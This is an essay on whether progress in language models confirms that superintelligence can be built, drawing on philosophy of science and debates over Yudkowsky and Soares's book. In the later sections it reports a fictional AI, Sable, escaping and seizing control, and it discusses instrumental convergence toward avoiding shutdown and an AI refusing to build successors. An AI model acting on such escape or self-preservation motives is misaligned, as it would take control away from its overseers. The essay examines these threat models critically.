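# Does progress in language models confirm that superintelligence can be built?

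## The feasibility premise, and what it means for evidence to be predicted or accommodated

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in practically every intellectual field. Nobody has built one, but arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to human extinction, or to a permanent loss of human control, depend on the claim that people can engineer one. This claim, the feasibility premise, does not specify how or when. Language models have improved quickly since 2020, and people who follow AI disagree about what that means for the premise. Some think the progress confirms it. Others reply that the premise's defenders would have claimed progress in any technique as support, and that they changed their account once they saw which technique was succeeding. A third group thinks that language models, however good, provide little evidence about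 machines far beyond human ability.

The premise that superintelligence can be built is much older than language models. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. It then follows the premise to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition of superintelligence deliberately leaves open how it would be built. For a long time there was little evidence to test the premise against. Alan Turing conceded in his landmark paper on machine intelligence that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views, and Burden et al. judge that the early writers who followed him had neither a formal framework nor observations to support such large claims. If language models bear on the premise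 at all, they might supply the missing observations.

### Four claims that often go under one name

Two people who argue about whether superintelligence "is possible" may not be arguing about the same thing. There are at least four claims in play:

1. Physical possibility: the laws of nature permit a superintelligence.
2. Engineering: people can build one by deliberate technical work.
3. Timing: people can build one within decades.
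4. Route: people will get there by a particular method, such as hand-designed code that improves itself, the emulation of a human brain, or neural networks at ever larger scale.

The feasibility premise is the engineering claim. It implies physical possibility, and the timing and route claims each imply the engineering claim, but the converses do not hold. Physics may permit a ship that crosses the galaxy even if no one can build it. Similarly, the engineering claim can still be true if a particular method fails completely.

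The argument for extinction risk depends on the engineering claim that people can build a superintelligence. If they cannot, there is no reason to worry about whether they could control one. In its simplest form, the argument does not depend on how a superintelligence is built, because a system that can outwit every government is dangerous however it was made. The method matters in more detailed versions, since explanations of why a system would acquire harmful aims tend to assume something about how it is made. The argument does not require a date either, since a superintelligence built in the year 2500 could still end humanity. But the practical advice that usually accompanies it, that governments and companies should act now, is much weaker if superintelligence is centuries away.

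Evidence that favours one method of building superintelligence is easily mistaken for evidence that superintelligence can be built at all. Suppose that in 2019 a forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance to people ever building one: 20 per cent that scaled neural networks would do it first, and 40 per cent that some other method would. After several years of watching language models, she changes these to 45 and 15 per cent. Her confidence in neural networks has more than doubled, but her confidence that people can build a superintelligence is still 60 per cent.

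### Language models and scaling

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. The network receives part of a passage and estimates what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until the estimates improve. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Scaling means improving a model mainly by using more parameters, data and computing power, with little change of design. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, stood out for its breadth. Developers had often trained earlier models for one task each, but Burden et al. describe how a user could get GPT-3 to add numbers, summarise a text, answer questions or write an essay by putting a description of the task or a few examples into the input. Training it took a great deal of hardware. The computing power used to train leading AI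 systems doubled about every two years up to 2010, and about every ten months from around 2015, according to an estimate that Burden et al. reproduce. When they wrote, they could still describe such models as generally not much use for practical work, but that judgement is now out of date. Developers have since added more computing power, data and training on problems with checkable answers, and the resulting models write working software and carry out long tasks on a computer with limited supervision.

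### Prediction, accommodation and the orbit of Mercury

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the early literature counted a consequence of a theory as a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed. Most philosophers now call a fact a prediction if it follows from a theory that was not built to fit it, and an accommodation if it fits because the theory was built or adjusted to fit it. Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether predictions deserve more weight than accommodations. William Whewell argued that they do, and John Stuart Mill argued that they don't.

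Mercury's orbit shows why the date is a poor test. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the sun, shifts slightly with each revolution, and Newton's theory of gravity left 43 seconds of arc per century of this shift unexplained (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). In Newton's law, the force of gravity falls off with the square of the distance. ThatsMaths' *Mercury’s Mercurial Orbit* (2022) recounts how the American astronomer Asaph Hall replaced the exponent 2 with 2.000000157, which he chose because it would produce the missing amount.

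Einstein presented his calculation to the Prussian Academy of Sciences on 18 November 1915, and he too got 43 seconds. But his formula contains only the strength of the sun's gravity, the size and shape of Mercury's orbit and the speed of light. Scientists had measured all of these for other purposes, so Einstein had no number he could adjust to get the right answer. Both men were explaining a fact that astronomers already knew, so a test based on dates rates their explanations equally, which seems plainly wrong.

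The philosopher Elie Zahar used this case in 1973 to argue for a different test, under which a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem that guided the theory's construction. His own example does not quite fit this test, because Mercury was one of Einstein's targets from early on. Einstein had written to a friend in 1907 that he hoped a new theory of gravitation would explain Mercury's motion, according to The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein's *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript*. In 1982 another philosopher, Gardner, pointed out that a theorist can hope to explain a fact without using it to build the theory. Evidence is use-novel for a theory if nobody used it to construct the theory, even if everyone already knew the evidence. Mercury's orbit is usually said to be a prediction of general relativity in this sense.

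Even in this textbook case, Mercury's orbit may have played some part in the construction of the theory. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso tried an earlier draft of the theory on Mercury and got only 18 of the 43 seconds. Einstein gave up the draft's equations in 1915, and the poor result may have helped push him towards the final ones. Weinstein (2022) discusses this history in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, list the episode among those that scholars have read in opposite ways. They also point out that it is fairly easy to establish whether a forecast came before the fact, but much harder to establish whether a theorist used a fact that was already available. A theorist may even tailor a theory to a known result without noticing. Where the record is unclear, they would treat the case as an accommodation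 and give it whatever credit an accommodation deserves.

Evidence can strongly support a claim even if the claim was fitted to it. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes borrows an example from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, in which someone calculates the average of a class's test scores. The scores support the stated average about as well as evidence can support anything, even though the average was derived from them. So a critic who shows that a proponent of superintelligence fitted a claim to the progress of language models has not yet shown that the progress gives the claim no support.

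The feasibility premise is decades older than GPT-3, so its early proponents cannot have built it to fit results that did not yet exist. But for a theory to predict a fact, the fact must also follow from the theory, or at least be more to be expected if the theory is true. It is not obvious that anything about networks that predict text follows from the claim that people can somehow build a superintelligence. Statements made after 2020 have the opposite weakness, since many of them fit language models very well but were made by people who had already seen those models.

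### Corroboration and confirmation

Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if it raises the probability of H, that is, if P(H | E) > P(H), where P(H | E) is the probability of H once E is known. If H was neither certain nor impossible beforehand, this happens exactly when E is more probable if H is true than if H is false. Confirmation comes in degrees and can be too slight to justify changing anyone's plans.

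Karl Popper, by contrast, called a theory corroborated when it survives a severe test, meaning that it makes a prediction that was highly improbable given earlier knowledge and the prediction comes true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that impressed him as a young man, Arthur Eddington's observation of starlight near the sun during the 1919 eclipse. Einstein's theory and Newton's gave different figures for how far the light would shift, so at least one had to fail, and Einstein's survived. Popper insisted that passing this risky test did not make the theory more likely to be true. Vincent (1963), in *Corroboration and Probability*, quotes his claim to have mathematically refuted every account that equates degree of corroboration with probability.

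People arguing about AI often use "corroborate" loosely, to mean confirmation by a successful prediction. Popper's standard is stricter, and the feasibility premise does badly by it. The premise has the form "there is a way to do this", and a failed attempt shows only that the attempt was not the way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that not finding a unicorn in one place does not establish that there are none elsewhere. No amount of disappointing software could strictly refute the premise, so on its own it is not falsifiable in the way Popper required. Evidence can still change its probability. If every approach to AI had stalled for a century, a sensible person would have thought the premise less likely, though not refuted.

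There is also a reason to prefer confirmation to corroboration for this question, whatever one thinks of Popper. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that corroboration concerns only a theory's past performance, and Popper gave no reason to expect a corroborated theory to do better in future than an untested rival. People who worry about superintelligence want to know about the future, so a measure of past performance alone would not help them much.

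### Hard core, protective belt and ad hoc repairs

Popper's standard looks too strict for ordinary science as well, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a replacement in *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973). He argued that scientists do not drop a theory merely because a fact contradicts it, and that we should judge a whole research programme. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, the central claims that its members refuse to give up. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core. These are adjustable assumptions that connect the core to observations.

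The core has observable consequences only when combined with the belt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that Newton's laws of motion and gravitation do not by themselves predict what will appear in the night sky. An astronomer has to add the positions, masses and velocities of the planets. If the prediction fails, it follows only that something in the core or the belt is false, and Newtonians made it a policy to look for the error in the belt.

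Lakatos had no objection to this policy, but he judged a programme by what its changes produced. A programme is progressive if its successive versions yield new and unexpected predictions and at least some of these come true. His favourite case was Edmond Halley, who observed a short stretch of a comet's path and used Newton's theory to work out when it would return. The comet returned after Halley and Newton were both dead. A programme is degenerating if its new versions yield no new predictions, or yield predictions that keep failing. Lakatos considered Marxism an example. He said Marxists had predicted that the working class would become poorer, then devised a theory of imperialism to explain why living standards had risen.

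Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, accepts that a young programme may take decades to have any success, and asks only that success come every now and then. But he says that once a programme stops anticipating new facts, its members may have to abandon its hard core.

The four claims fit this scheme naturally. The engineering claim is the core. The belt holds the assumptions about method, date, how much hardware is needed, and which abilities machines will acquire first. A proponent who once expected hand-designed self-improving code and now expects scaled neural networks has changed the belt and kept the core. On Lakatos's view, that change is legitimate in itself, but it should be judged by whether the new version led to a surprising prediction that came true. Douglas and Magnus draw a similar distinction between a testable theory and the looser framework in which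 people form it. The theory's success gives the framework some support, and its failure counts against the framework.

A repair that only protects the core is called ad hoc. The standard example comes from eighteenth-century chemistry, when many chemists believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. Some substances, however, weigh more after burning than before, which is odd if something has left them. Barnes recounts how Gren, a defender of the theory, proposed that phlogiston has negative weight, so that losing it makes a substance heavier. Even some supporters of phlogiston found this unconvincing, because the proposal was designed to explain the weight gain and predicted little else that chemists could look for.

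An adjustment made to save a theory can be legitimate. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They could then calculate where the planet must be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Popper's rule separates this case from negative weight well enough. An adjustment is ad hoc if its author introduces it to deal with one difficulty and nobody can test it independently of that difficulty. Zahar added that an adjustment can also be ad hoc because its new predictions have not been confirmed, or because it clashes with the way the programme normally works. Negative weight arguably has that last defect too.

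By the same rule, a writer who decided in 2023 that neural networks had always been the obvious route to superintelligence, and drew no further consequence from this, would be in Gren's position. A writer who changed her mind about the method and then correctly predicted what larger models could do would be closer to the astronomers. The word "premise" covers both cases, so we cannot tell from the label alone which kind of adjustment took place.

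### The question in exact form

Language models tested a claim about superintelligence if someone could have used the claim, with auxiliary assumptions fixed before the results came in, to form an expectation about the models that might have failed and that rival views did not share. The claim of physical possibility meets this standard only if some result would have been less likely in a world whose laws forbid superintelligence. The engineering claim meets it only if the progress was more likely if people can build a superintelligence than if something prevents them. The timing claim requires dated forecasts, and the route claim requires people who named the method beforehand.

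## The case that language models corroborate the premise

People who think language models have confirmed the feasibility premise usually reason from what the premise rules out. If engineers can build a superintelligence, then general intelligence cannot depend on something that machines will always lack. Their argument has four steps:

1. The premise implies that general intelligence needs no ingredient that machines are bound to lack.
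2. Many well-informed people thought there was such an ingredient, so anyone who asserted the premise risked being wrong.
3. Developers then trained systems by one general procedure, and the systems became competent in many fields.
4. People who held the premise had reason to expect something like this, and people who believed in a missing ingredient did not.

They conclude that the progress corroborates the premise, in the loose sense of the word.

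Nate Soares, a proponent, wrote down much of the argument in 2015, five years before GPT-3, so it is not just hindsight. His *Four Background Claims* set out the assumptions behind the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first organisations to warn about superintelligence. He claimed that people have a general ability to solve problems, and that machines could become much more intelligent than any human. He also listed the views he rejected. One was that general intelligence does not exist and people have only a collection of special-purpose modules, in which case computers would keep getting better at chess or driving without ever becoming general. Others were that brains do something no computer can replicate, that the algorithms behind intelligence are too complex for people to program for many centuries, and that humans are already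 near the peak of possible intelligence.

Language models are evidence against only some of these views. Someone who believed in separate modules in 2015 should have expected separate programs for translation, arithmetic and programming, but a single network now does all three. Language models also weaken the view that intelligence is too complex to program, since developers got this far without deciphering its algorithms. The claim that brains do something special is harder to test. Soares had already pointed out that a special human feature, such as conscious experience, would not matter unless it stopped people from building machines that solve problems.

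Progress towards the human level is not evidence against the idea that humans are near the peak of intelligence, because someone who holds that idea expects machines to catch up with people and then stall. So even if the four-step argument works, it counts only against a barrier below the human level and leaves open a ceiling near it. Soares argued against such a ceiling with other evidence: aeroplanes fly faster than birds, and physics seems to allow a computer to simulate a human brain at thousands of times its normal speed.

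The last step also needs more than the premise, which does not by itself imply that one simple procedure will produce broad competence. Soares came closer to showing this by arguing that the genus *Homo* split from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, which is very little time for natural selection, so whatever sets humans apart cannot be extremely complicated. If so, engineers might get general ability by adding a little to a much simpler system. This is an auxiliary assumption, and it deserves most of the credit for predicting broad competence.

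### Raising intelligence without a theory of it

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks recent AI has removed one old reason to doubt the premise, which was that nobody understands intelligence well enough to build it. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he replies to critics who say that people worried about superintelligence treat intelligence as a mysterious essence. He thinks the everyday concept of intelligence is enough, and compares it to strength. Calling one person stronger than another means he would do better at lifting weights, boxing, gripping things and so on, and the word is useful because these abilities tend to go together.

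Intellectual abilities tend to go together. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, close to the 0.76 he gives for the grip strength of a person's two hands. He sees the same pattern in animals and machines. Humans would beat chimpanzees at both parts of the SAT, and GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at both.

Alexander recalls that in the 2000s and 2010s it was fashionable to dismiss general intelligence as a mirage. Some researchers thought AI needed emotions, a body or curiosity. Others thought specialists would have to build it slowly, with linguists putting their knowledge of language into programs and neuroscientists designing machine vision. OpenAI instead trained a very large network on a great deal of data, which worked better. This is an example of what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls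 the bitter lesson, that adding computing power and data keeps beating clever attempts to build in human understanding. Alexander thinks that a big enough network, arranged cleverly and trained on enough data, would be smarter than humans in many ways, though perhaps not all.

If he is right, engineers can raise intelligence without a theory of it, much as farmers bred better cattle before anyone knew about genes. That supports the premise, but most of the researchers he describes did not rule out intelligent machines. A roboticist who says AI needs a body is proposing another way to build it. When her method loses to OpenAI's, that is evidence about which method works better, and she and OpenAI may have agreed all along that engineers can build AI.

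Alexander's evidence also covers a limited range, from frogs to people and from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A superintelligence would be far outside that range. He admits that his argument shows only that an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs ever better AI, is a coherent idea, not that one will happen.

### Changes of mind in 2023

The four-step argument depends on opponents having believed in a barrier. The most famous people to change their minds about AI do not quite fit that description. Those who did so in 2023 include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

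Hinton told the *New York Times* that May that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that researchers, himself included, had revised their estimates for human-level AI from decades or even centuries to perhaps a few years or decades. Hofstadter said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. But he added that he had never seen a reason in principle why computers could not rival human intelligence, and had only thought the goal too distant to worry about.

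These revisions are mainly about timing. Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky collect more such revisions in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In 2021, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049, and by 2023 it expected it in 2033. A forecaster who had always thought such an AI was possible could still have made that 16-year revision.

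Hinton also changed his mind about whether machines would surpass people. He told *MIT Technology Review* in May 2023 that GPT-4 seemed to know hundreds of times more than any one person, although it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. He took this as a sign that its learning method might be better than the brain's. He added that many copies of a digital network can share what each learns. If he is right, language models provide some evidence that machine intelligence can go well beyond the human level. But developers trained GPT-4 on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its knowledge may be due more to the amount of training than to a better learning method.

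When experts decide that superintelligence will arrive sooner than they thought, this can also be some evidence that it can be built at all. Someone who puts a technology centuries away usually suspects that there are obstacles nobody has identified yet. If several of the expected obstacles turn out not to exist, it becomes less likely that one of the others is impossible to overcome. But an expert's surprise at recent progress is much weaker evidence that superintelligence can be built if the expert always believed it could be than if they had denied it.

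### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction between easy and hard calls about the future can explain how someone might be right about the premise and wrong about dates and methods. In a passage from their book that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his *Book Review*, they say that one relatively easy kind of call is predicting that someone will eventually do something the laws of physics seem to permit. Predicting exactly when is hard, and "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints."

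In this debate, "easy call" can mean either that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence or that everyone will die if somebody does. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) presents the second claim as the book's easy call. Even if language models proved that people can build a superintelligence, the claim that it would kill everyone would still need its own defence.

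The rule about physics is less reliable than it looks, because the examples given for it are all successes. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, summarises the book's examples of aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets, which all once seemed out of reach although physics permitted them. Physics also seems to permit a crewed voyage to another star, but nobody knows whether people will ever make one. Kraus also reports Yudkowsky and Soares's further reasons for expecting superintelligence, which are that AI companies are openly trying to build it, that they have strong financial motives, and that AI may speed up AI research. These reasons make a serious attempt very likely, but it might still fail.

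On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard. When he warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. But he had a method in mind. He had worked out that neutrons could set off a chain reaction, and physicists could check whether uranium would sustain one. The engineering claim names neither a date nor a method, and Szilard is a good precedent only for leaving out the date.

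The distinction between easy and hard predictions would be an excuse if Yudkowsky and MIRI had drawn it only after getting the hard ones wrong. For predictions about dates, they drew it beforehand. Yudkowsky wrote in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008) that the future is hard to predict and that he felt compelled to accept only a few propositions about it. MIRI's research agenda, quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, predicted only that AI would "one day" reach human level and that superintelligence would probably follow. Soares wrote in 2015 that MIRI's researchers tended not to have strong beliefs about when human-level AI would arrive, although he thought it likely within a century. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, published almost three years before GPT-3, announced an essay in which Yudkowsky argued that people can sometimes say what a technology will do once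 it exists, but can rarely say with confidence when it will arrive.

The record on methods is worse. In the same 2008 post, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that improved itself explosively would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. He called this a naive version of the argument, but it is still a bold claim. One commenter complained that he kept arguing that a sudden takeoff was possible and then treating it as inevitable. MIRI made a different call about the path in 2015, when Soares wrote that intelligence looked like "something we will be able to comprehend and program into machines." By 2025 he and Yudkowsky were describing AI as something developers grow without understanding. They had made some hard calls despite warning against them before the evidence came in.

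### Can a claim with no date and no method fail?

A critic may object that no disappointment can ever count against someone who names neither a date nor a method. In his 2025 Astral Codex Ten review of the book, Alexander mocks one version of this complaint, made by people who refuse to consider a danger without a precise mathematical model of when and why it will happen, yet worry about AI eroding social trust without a model of that either. He is right that a vague warning can be worth acting on, but that does not tell us whether language models confirm the premise.

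Yudkowsky had given a better answer in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He is not good enough at chess to predict Garry Kasparov's moves against a weaker grandmaster, but he can predict that Kasparov will win. Likewise, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. The prediction that Kasparov will win is vague, since very many final positions would satisfy it, but it is still a real prediction because very many others would refute it.

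This shows that a claim can be testable without specifying the path to the outcome. But both examples have a deadline, since the chess game ends and Yudkowsky has a flight to catch. The engineering claim has no deadline after which everyone can agree that it failed. Both examples also rest on the assumption that the person can succeed. Kasparov has a long record of beating grandmasters, and the friend knows the city. AI companies clearly want to build a superintelligence, but the dispute is about whether they can.

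Evidence can support a claim that has no date. Suppose that in 2015 one person accepted the premise and thought that machines would probably become broadly competent within the next century, with a 10 per cent chance of this happening by 2025. A second person believed in a barrier below the human level and put the chance at 1 per cent. When such machines appeared, the evidence favoured the first person's view by 10 to 1, even though she had expected to wait much longer. If they had not appeared by 2025, the evidence would have favoured the second person's view by only 99 to 90.

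It was fair that she could gain much more than she could lose, because by her own estimate the small loss was nine times as likely as the large gain. If she had given a bolder 50 per cent, success would have favoured her by 50 to 1, and failure would have counted against her much more. Her silence about the date therefore weakened the test but didn't make it worthless.

These numbers are invented. Real ones would depend on where the sceptic placed the barrier and whether he accepted that a language model had crossed it.

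### Darwin's theory of inheritance

Scientists have sometimes been right about their main claim but wrong about the mechanism, as Charles Darwin was. Natural selection requires offspring to inherit their parents' advantages, but Darwin did not know how inheritance works. In 1868 he proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which he called gemmules, that collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. His cousin Francis Galton tested the idea by transfusing blood between rabbits of different breeds, but found no effect on the colour of their young. Darwin replied that he had never said the gemmules travelled in the blood.

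Darwin's theory of gemmules was wrong, but his theory of natural selection survived. Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas showed that parents pass on discrete units of heredity, and by the 1930s biologists had combined natural selection with genetics. Few people now think they were just rescuing Darwin from a failed prediction. Proponents of superintelligence could tell a similar story. They expected engineers to understand intelligence and write it down as a program. Developers trained enormous networks instead, but the claim that superintelligence can be built survived.

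However, the comparison makes the premise look better supported than it is. Darwin had a great deal of evidence that did not depend on gemmules, including fossils, the distribution of species on islands and the results of domestic breeding. Mendel's units, which parents pass on intact, also solved a problem for natural selection. Many naturalists had assumed that offspring blend their parents' traits, and the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out in 1867 that blending would dilute a rare advantage until it disappeared. Scaled networks have similarly supported the premise by showing that engineers need not wait for a theory of intelligence, but so far they have shown this only for the abilities that networks have acquired.

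Natural selection is a mechanism, and it rules out some possible findings. Darwin wrote that his theory would break down if anyone found a complex organ that could not have formed through many slight modifications. The claim that superintelligence can be built specifies no mechanism. It is more like the older idea that species change, which Jean-Baptiste Lamarck defended half a century before *On the Origin of Species* with a mechanism that turned out to be wrong. Biologists give Lamarck credit for seeing that species change, but they give Darwin much more for explaining why. If people build a superintelligence by scaling neural networks, the early proponents who expected to write it by hand will deserve roughly as much credit as Lamarck.

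## The case that the premise merely absorbed language models

Many of the people who now worry most about language models once expected superintelligence to come from a different kind of system. In the 2000s, the best-known version of their argument featured a seed AI, a hand-designed program that would rewrite its own code, with each version better at the rewriting than the last. Researchers instead made progress by scaling up neural networks. The proponents kept their conclusion but changed their account of how machines would become superintelligent. Critics say that language models fit the argument only because its defenders altered it to fit, and that the defenders deserve no more credit for this than Gren did for giving phlogiston negative weight.

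The expected route to superintelligence did change, but the premise that it can be built never specified a route. A critic who argues that the premise merely absorbed language models has to show either that its holders adjusted it or that it had so little content that any outcome would have been consistent with it.

### Collier's complaint

Clara Collier (2025) made the case for accommodation in *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine *Asterisk* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. She counts herself among the people who seriously worry about superintelligence, but she complains that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot change their minds. Yudkowsky worked out the core of his view in blog posts written mostly between 2005 and 2008, when he pictured AI as hand-coded. Like most researchers then, he saw little potential in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Collier credits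 him with later admitting that this was a mistake. But the 2025 book discusses deep learning at length and comes to the same conclusions as the old posts.

Collier's best example concerns what an AI would want. The book argues that developers grow modern AIs instead of crafting them, so they cannot put human values in by hand, and the AIs will end up with strange values of their own. According to Collier, Yudkowsky had already reached this conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that developers would craft AIs. His reason then was that an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself. If both crafted and grown AIs end up with alien values, learning that AIs are grown should not have made anyone more worried.

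Collier also brings up Yudkowsky's earlier prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein. By 2025, language models had spent years in that range, and their progress had roughly followed scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data that go into it. Collier thinks the book's argument still depends on a sudden leap in ability, an idea that takes up two sentences of its introduction. She concludes that the book's thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence", because the authors use facts that support it and otherwise rely on pure reasoning.

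These are fair complaints about route, speed and motive. But Collier's view on feasibility is closer to that of people who think language models confirm the premise. She writes that by far the most compelling argument that extraordinarily advanced AIs might one day exist is that fairly advanced ones exist now and keep improving. She objects that Yudkowsky and Soares need this argument but, as she reads them, deny that we can learn anything about future systems from present ones.

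### Harms's reply, and what Collier withdrew

Max Harms (2025), a colleague of the authors at MIRI, replied to Collier's review in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, posted on the forum LessWrong. The review had originally described an intelligence explosion as "load-bearing for everything that follows" in the book. Harms argues that the book's argument does not need one. Its middle chapters tell a story about an AI called Sable, which cannot improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after it has taken control from humanity. Harms says the authors wrote the story this way to show that the danger does not depend on rapid self-improvement.

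He also quotes a summary of the book that argues for feasibility by pointing out that chess and Go programs reached the human level and kept improving until they were far beyond it, and that machines have advantages over brains in speed and memory. This argument does not depend on takeoff or language models. Proponents could have used the chess example in the 1990s, so they did not have to adjust this part of their case when language models arrived.

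Collier had predicted that Yudkowsky and Soares would say the essentials do not depend on any particular kind of AI, and Harms answered, "Yes! Exactly!" He thinks the book discusses language models because readers know them and because they show how little developers understand about what they build. He says the book also makes clear that there is no guarantee language models will reach superintelligence. He remembers the 2006 argument differently. In his account, the problem was always that nobody knew how to write down the right values or specify a process that would find them. If he is right, growing an AI and crafting one both run into this problem, and Yudkowsky was consistent. But the chapter on how AIs are grown would then illustrate an old argument more than it adds a new one.

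In the comments, Collier withdrew part of her charge. She had tried in several drafts to distinguish an intelligence explosion from a fast takeoff and from a radical discontinuity, but settled on the most extreme wording, which she now agreed was inaccurate. The review now says that without some radical discontinuity, it is very hard to believe that doom is certain.

Collier still holds that the book needs a large gap between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. In the book's story, engineers leave an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it comes up with a workable plan to escape. Collier argues that if Sable is only doing more of what existing models already do, studying those models should help people contain it. If it differs more deeply, the authors need to give readers a reason to expect the jump. She also doubts that every superintelligence with bad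 aims could take over the world, since the bioengineering in such stories might need many slow laboratory experiments. Other commenters objected that she had misread the story, in which earlier models have similar thoughts but are not clever enough to act on them.

By this stage Collier and Harms were disagreeing about whether a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, but neither doubted that people could build one. One commenter thought Collier had given language models too much credit as evidence for this. He argued that I. J. Good already had compelling reasons to expect superintelligent machines, because the human brain shows what is possible and has known limitations that machines need not share. He thought today's AI justifies only a little more confidence.

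### Human-like motives

The older claims that language models have weakened most are those about what an AI would want. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), which Peter Salib co-wrote, describes two of them. Orthogonality is the claim that you can't infer from a system's intelligence whether its goals are good. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some behaviours, such as gathering resources or avoiding being switched off, help with almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals will tend towards them. Many writers inferred from these claims that a highly capable AI would pursue some arbitrary goal to destructive extremes.

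Salib and his co-author point out that language models learned by imitating people and seem to have vaguely human goals. The models also became excellent at reasoning without turning into single-minded maximisers, which the older argument gave no reason to expect. A proponent who now says that human-like chatbots were always going to come first would be fitting the argument to the evidence after the fact. Salib and his co-author also warn that the trend could reverse, because developers now also train models to get correct answers to hard problems, which is closer to the training that produced inhuman chess programs.

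None of this counts against feasibility, since a superintelligence with kind, human-like aims would still be a superintelligence. Salib's argument about motives is more relevant. He thinks a rational AI might refuse to build a more powerful successor because it could not be sure the successor would share its goals. That would be an obstacle if people could build superintelligence only with the willing help of AIs, but it would not stop developers who can keep improving the systems themselves.

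### A worry from 1879

*AI Doomerism in 1879* (David Gross, 2025), a LessWrong post, reproduces a chapter from George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. The narrator, Theophrastus, has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the bad ones. He imagines later machines that reason, repair themselves and reproduce, until natural selection drives people out. His friend Trost objects that machines depend on people to build and tend them. Theophrastus replies that, by Trost's own account, machines need less tending as they improve.

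Gross was surprised at how well Eliot had anticipated modern fears. A commenter whom others in the discussion call Matthew (probably Matthew Barnett, who often writes on the site) argued that if somebody could state the core worry in 1879, the case for AI doom cannot rest in any deep way on the technical details of deep learning. Another commenter compared this to saying that the Wright brothers' confidence in their aeroplane owed nothing to engineering, because Leonardo da Vinci had believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics. People can think of a hypothesis long before they have the evidence to judge how likely it is.

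Matthew agreed that nineteenth-century reasoning could show that doom is possible, but he was asking about people who think it is likely. If the old reasoning supports a probability of 5 per cent and the facts of deep learning raise it to 95, those facts are the main reason for the belief. If the old reasoning already supports 95 per cent, deep learning has little to do with it. He thought MIRI's position was like the first case, and cited the announcement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which warns of a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques".

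Several commenters on *AI Doomerism in 1879* replied that the main arguments never claimed to rest on deep learning. One described them as theoretical arguments about agency and goals, many of which are older than deep learning. Garrett Baker separated the probability that AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives soon from the probability that it arrives soon. Rising test scores can raise the second probability even if the first comes from old arguments. Matthew answered that an earlier arrival does not make doom more likely unless the faster method is also more dangerous. That seems right for someone who always expected superintelligence eventually, although less time to prepare could also make things worse.

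The commenters were arguing about doom, but the same reasoning applies to feasibility. Proponents who say their case was never about deep learning have a good answer to the charge that they adjusted their case. They cannot also claim that it predicted deep learning's success, though that success can still be evidence for the premise.

### Could any result count against the premise?

Critics also say that believers in superintelligence have protected their view against every possible result. On this account, believers reject historical comparisons by saying that no earlier technology was like superintelligence, and they answer any obstacle by saying that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find a way round it. Because nobody can describe the machine in detail, they can always say that it differs from today's systems in whatever way their argument requires.

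This is a serious objection to confident claims about what a superintelligence would do. Collier makes a version of it when she says she is not persuaded by the bare statement that something smart enough could get around any safeguard. The objection is weaker against the feasibility premise, because that premise is about what human engineers can do. If they fail to make a larger network perform better, they can't appeal to the ingenuity of a machine they haven't built.

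The charge does apply to one version of the premise, which relies on self-improvement. People who expect to reach superintelligence by building a modest AI that then does the rest of the research are assuming that the AI will solve problems they could not solve themselves. The remedy is to measure whether AI systems speed up research on AI, and by how much.

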